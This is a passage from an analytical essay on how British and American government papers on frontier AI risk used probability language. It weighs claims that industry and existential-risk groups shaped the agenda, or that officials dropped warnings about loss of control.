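The effect of a hedge also depends on how readers interpret it. For *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Bonnie Wintle and colleagues showed 924 people online short statements containing phrases from the American intelligence community's official list, such as "very unlikely", and asked what probability each phrase conveyed. Some participants had no guidance, while others could open a table of the official percentages, see them by moving the mouse over the phrase, or read them in brackets beside it. On average, answers matched the official meaning 32% of the time with no guidance and 66% of the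 time with the brackets. The table and the mouse-over text made no substantial difference.

The participants were not officials, but experienced readers of intelligence reports also disagreed in an earlier test, which Richards Heuer, a former CIA analyst, described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The 23 NATO officers who took it broadly agreed on what "better than even" meant but differed widely over other phrases.

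GO-Science printed its table of percentages at the back of the 2023 paper, and a separate table made little difference in Wintle's experiment. Most ministers who read that "many experts" thought an existential threat "highly unlikely" therefore probably relied on their own sense of the phrase. City AM's *No10* ran under a headline about the government being unable to rule out a threat to humanity, and it attributed "highly unlikely" to experts inside GO-Science, although the office had been reporting the views of others.

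"Highly unlikely" means 10–20% in the GO-Science paper and 5–25% in the UK Government register. The register also excludes "highly unlikely variations" of a risk before scoring it. Yet a severe pandemic is highly unlikely under the register's own table, and the register scores its likelihood at 4 out of 5. The phrase must therefore mean something much rarer when officials use it to exclude a scenario. A department deciding whether to exclude the worst AI scenarios could not tell from GO-Science's summary which meaning applied.

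### The charge that industry and existential-risk groups captured the agenda

After Sunak's speech, the Science Media Centre published comments from Mike Cook of King's College London and Michael Rovatsos of Edinburgh. Cook saw "the influence of private companies" in the government's messaging and thought that claims about extinction distracted people from harms already happening. Rovatsos expected the new safety institute to concentrate on narrow security threats, probably in close collaboration with the dominant companies. A few days later, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, told Sunak in a letter that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities AI affects most.

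Two academic studies support parts of the case, though neither examined how GO-Science chose its experts. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy specialists for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study of industry influence in the United States. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, more than any other channel of influence. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described overlapping communities concerned with existential risk that produce and spread ideas through web forums, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argued that members of these communities have a continuing influence on the debate because they work across industry, universities and policy organisations.

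A critic could use these findings to argue strongly that companies benefit when governments discuss hypothetical future systems, because the discussion makes their products look powerful and takes time away from rules for products already on sale. The critic could add that existential-risk groups supply the arguments, and that one of GO-Science's sources for its routes to catastrophe was a post on LessWrong, the kind of forum Ahmed and colleagues studied. The UK Government paper itself includes a warning that the makers of a few closed models might have disproportionate influence over their own regulation. It also describes commercial incentives as highly likely to affect what industry figures say in private as well as in public, yet more than a quarter of its named experts came from AI companies.

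On this argument, the choice of frontier AI as the subject was enough, so neither group needed to dictate conclusions. Kieran Zucker of Leeds pointed out that most of the risks apply equally to the narrower AI products companies were already selling.

But loss of control is not prominent in most of the documents, as we would expect it to be if these groups had controlled the conclusions. PCAST's working group included senior people from several technology companies, and it wrote almost nothing about catastrophe. Sceptical research also reached officials. Harish Tayyar Madabushi of Bath noted that the science department's discussion paper had cited his work on language models, which he believes removes a main reason to fear them. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute had expected the government to dwell on "far-fetched long-term risks" and was relieved to find more about near-term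 ones.

The argument about the agenda is harder to answer. Sunak's government chose a subject on which a few companies held most of the knowledge, and it gave less attention to the systems already making decisions about people's jobs and benefits. That choice would have given the companies influence whether or not anyone lobbied for it. But the choice affected the Bletchley papers far more than the risk registers or the American reports, so industry capture cannot explain the record as a whole.

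### The charge that officials filtered out the warnings

The opposite criticism is that scientists gave governments good reasons for alarm, which officials removed or weakened. Few people have made exactly this accusation, but several have come close. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argued that society's response was too weak given how fast AI might advance. Nicole Wheeler, a Birmingham researcher whose work on AI-enabled biological attacks the British papers had used, said after Sunak's speech that the risks they described were "not over-hyped". She wanted safeguards in place well before anyone could be confident that superintelligence was close, and argued that governments should not wait for evidence of harm.

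The Chronic Risks Analysis is the best evidence for the criticism, because GO-Science helped write it and left out a danger that its earlier paper had described. In February 2026, the security minister also avoided saying whether the next national register would cover that danger.

Officials can reasonably defend their approach. They published the ten paragraphs when they could have kept them internal, and they were willing to print alarming material about weapons. The rule that kept AI out of the scored register also kept out climate change, which is not a fringe concern. And in 2023 it was far from clear that the warnings were well founded, because most of the evidence was theoretical and Science Media Centre contributors such as Madabushi rejected the idea of an existential threat outright.

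These replies do not answer a weaker version of the criticism, which does not depend on anyone having suppressed anything. Register officials separated chronic risks from acute ones, the chronic analysis began with current evidence, and the science department kept its scenarios in its own register. Each decision was defensible, but together they meant that the public planning documents omitted a danger GO-Science had described in 2023.

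The government could settle part of the dispute by releasing the AI entry from the classified chronic risks assessment of January 2025. If that entry discussed loss of control and the public version from July did not, someone removed the discussion before publication. If neither version discussed it, the more likely explanation is the template, or that officials never thought to include it.
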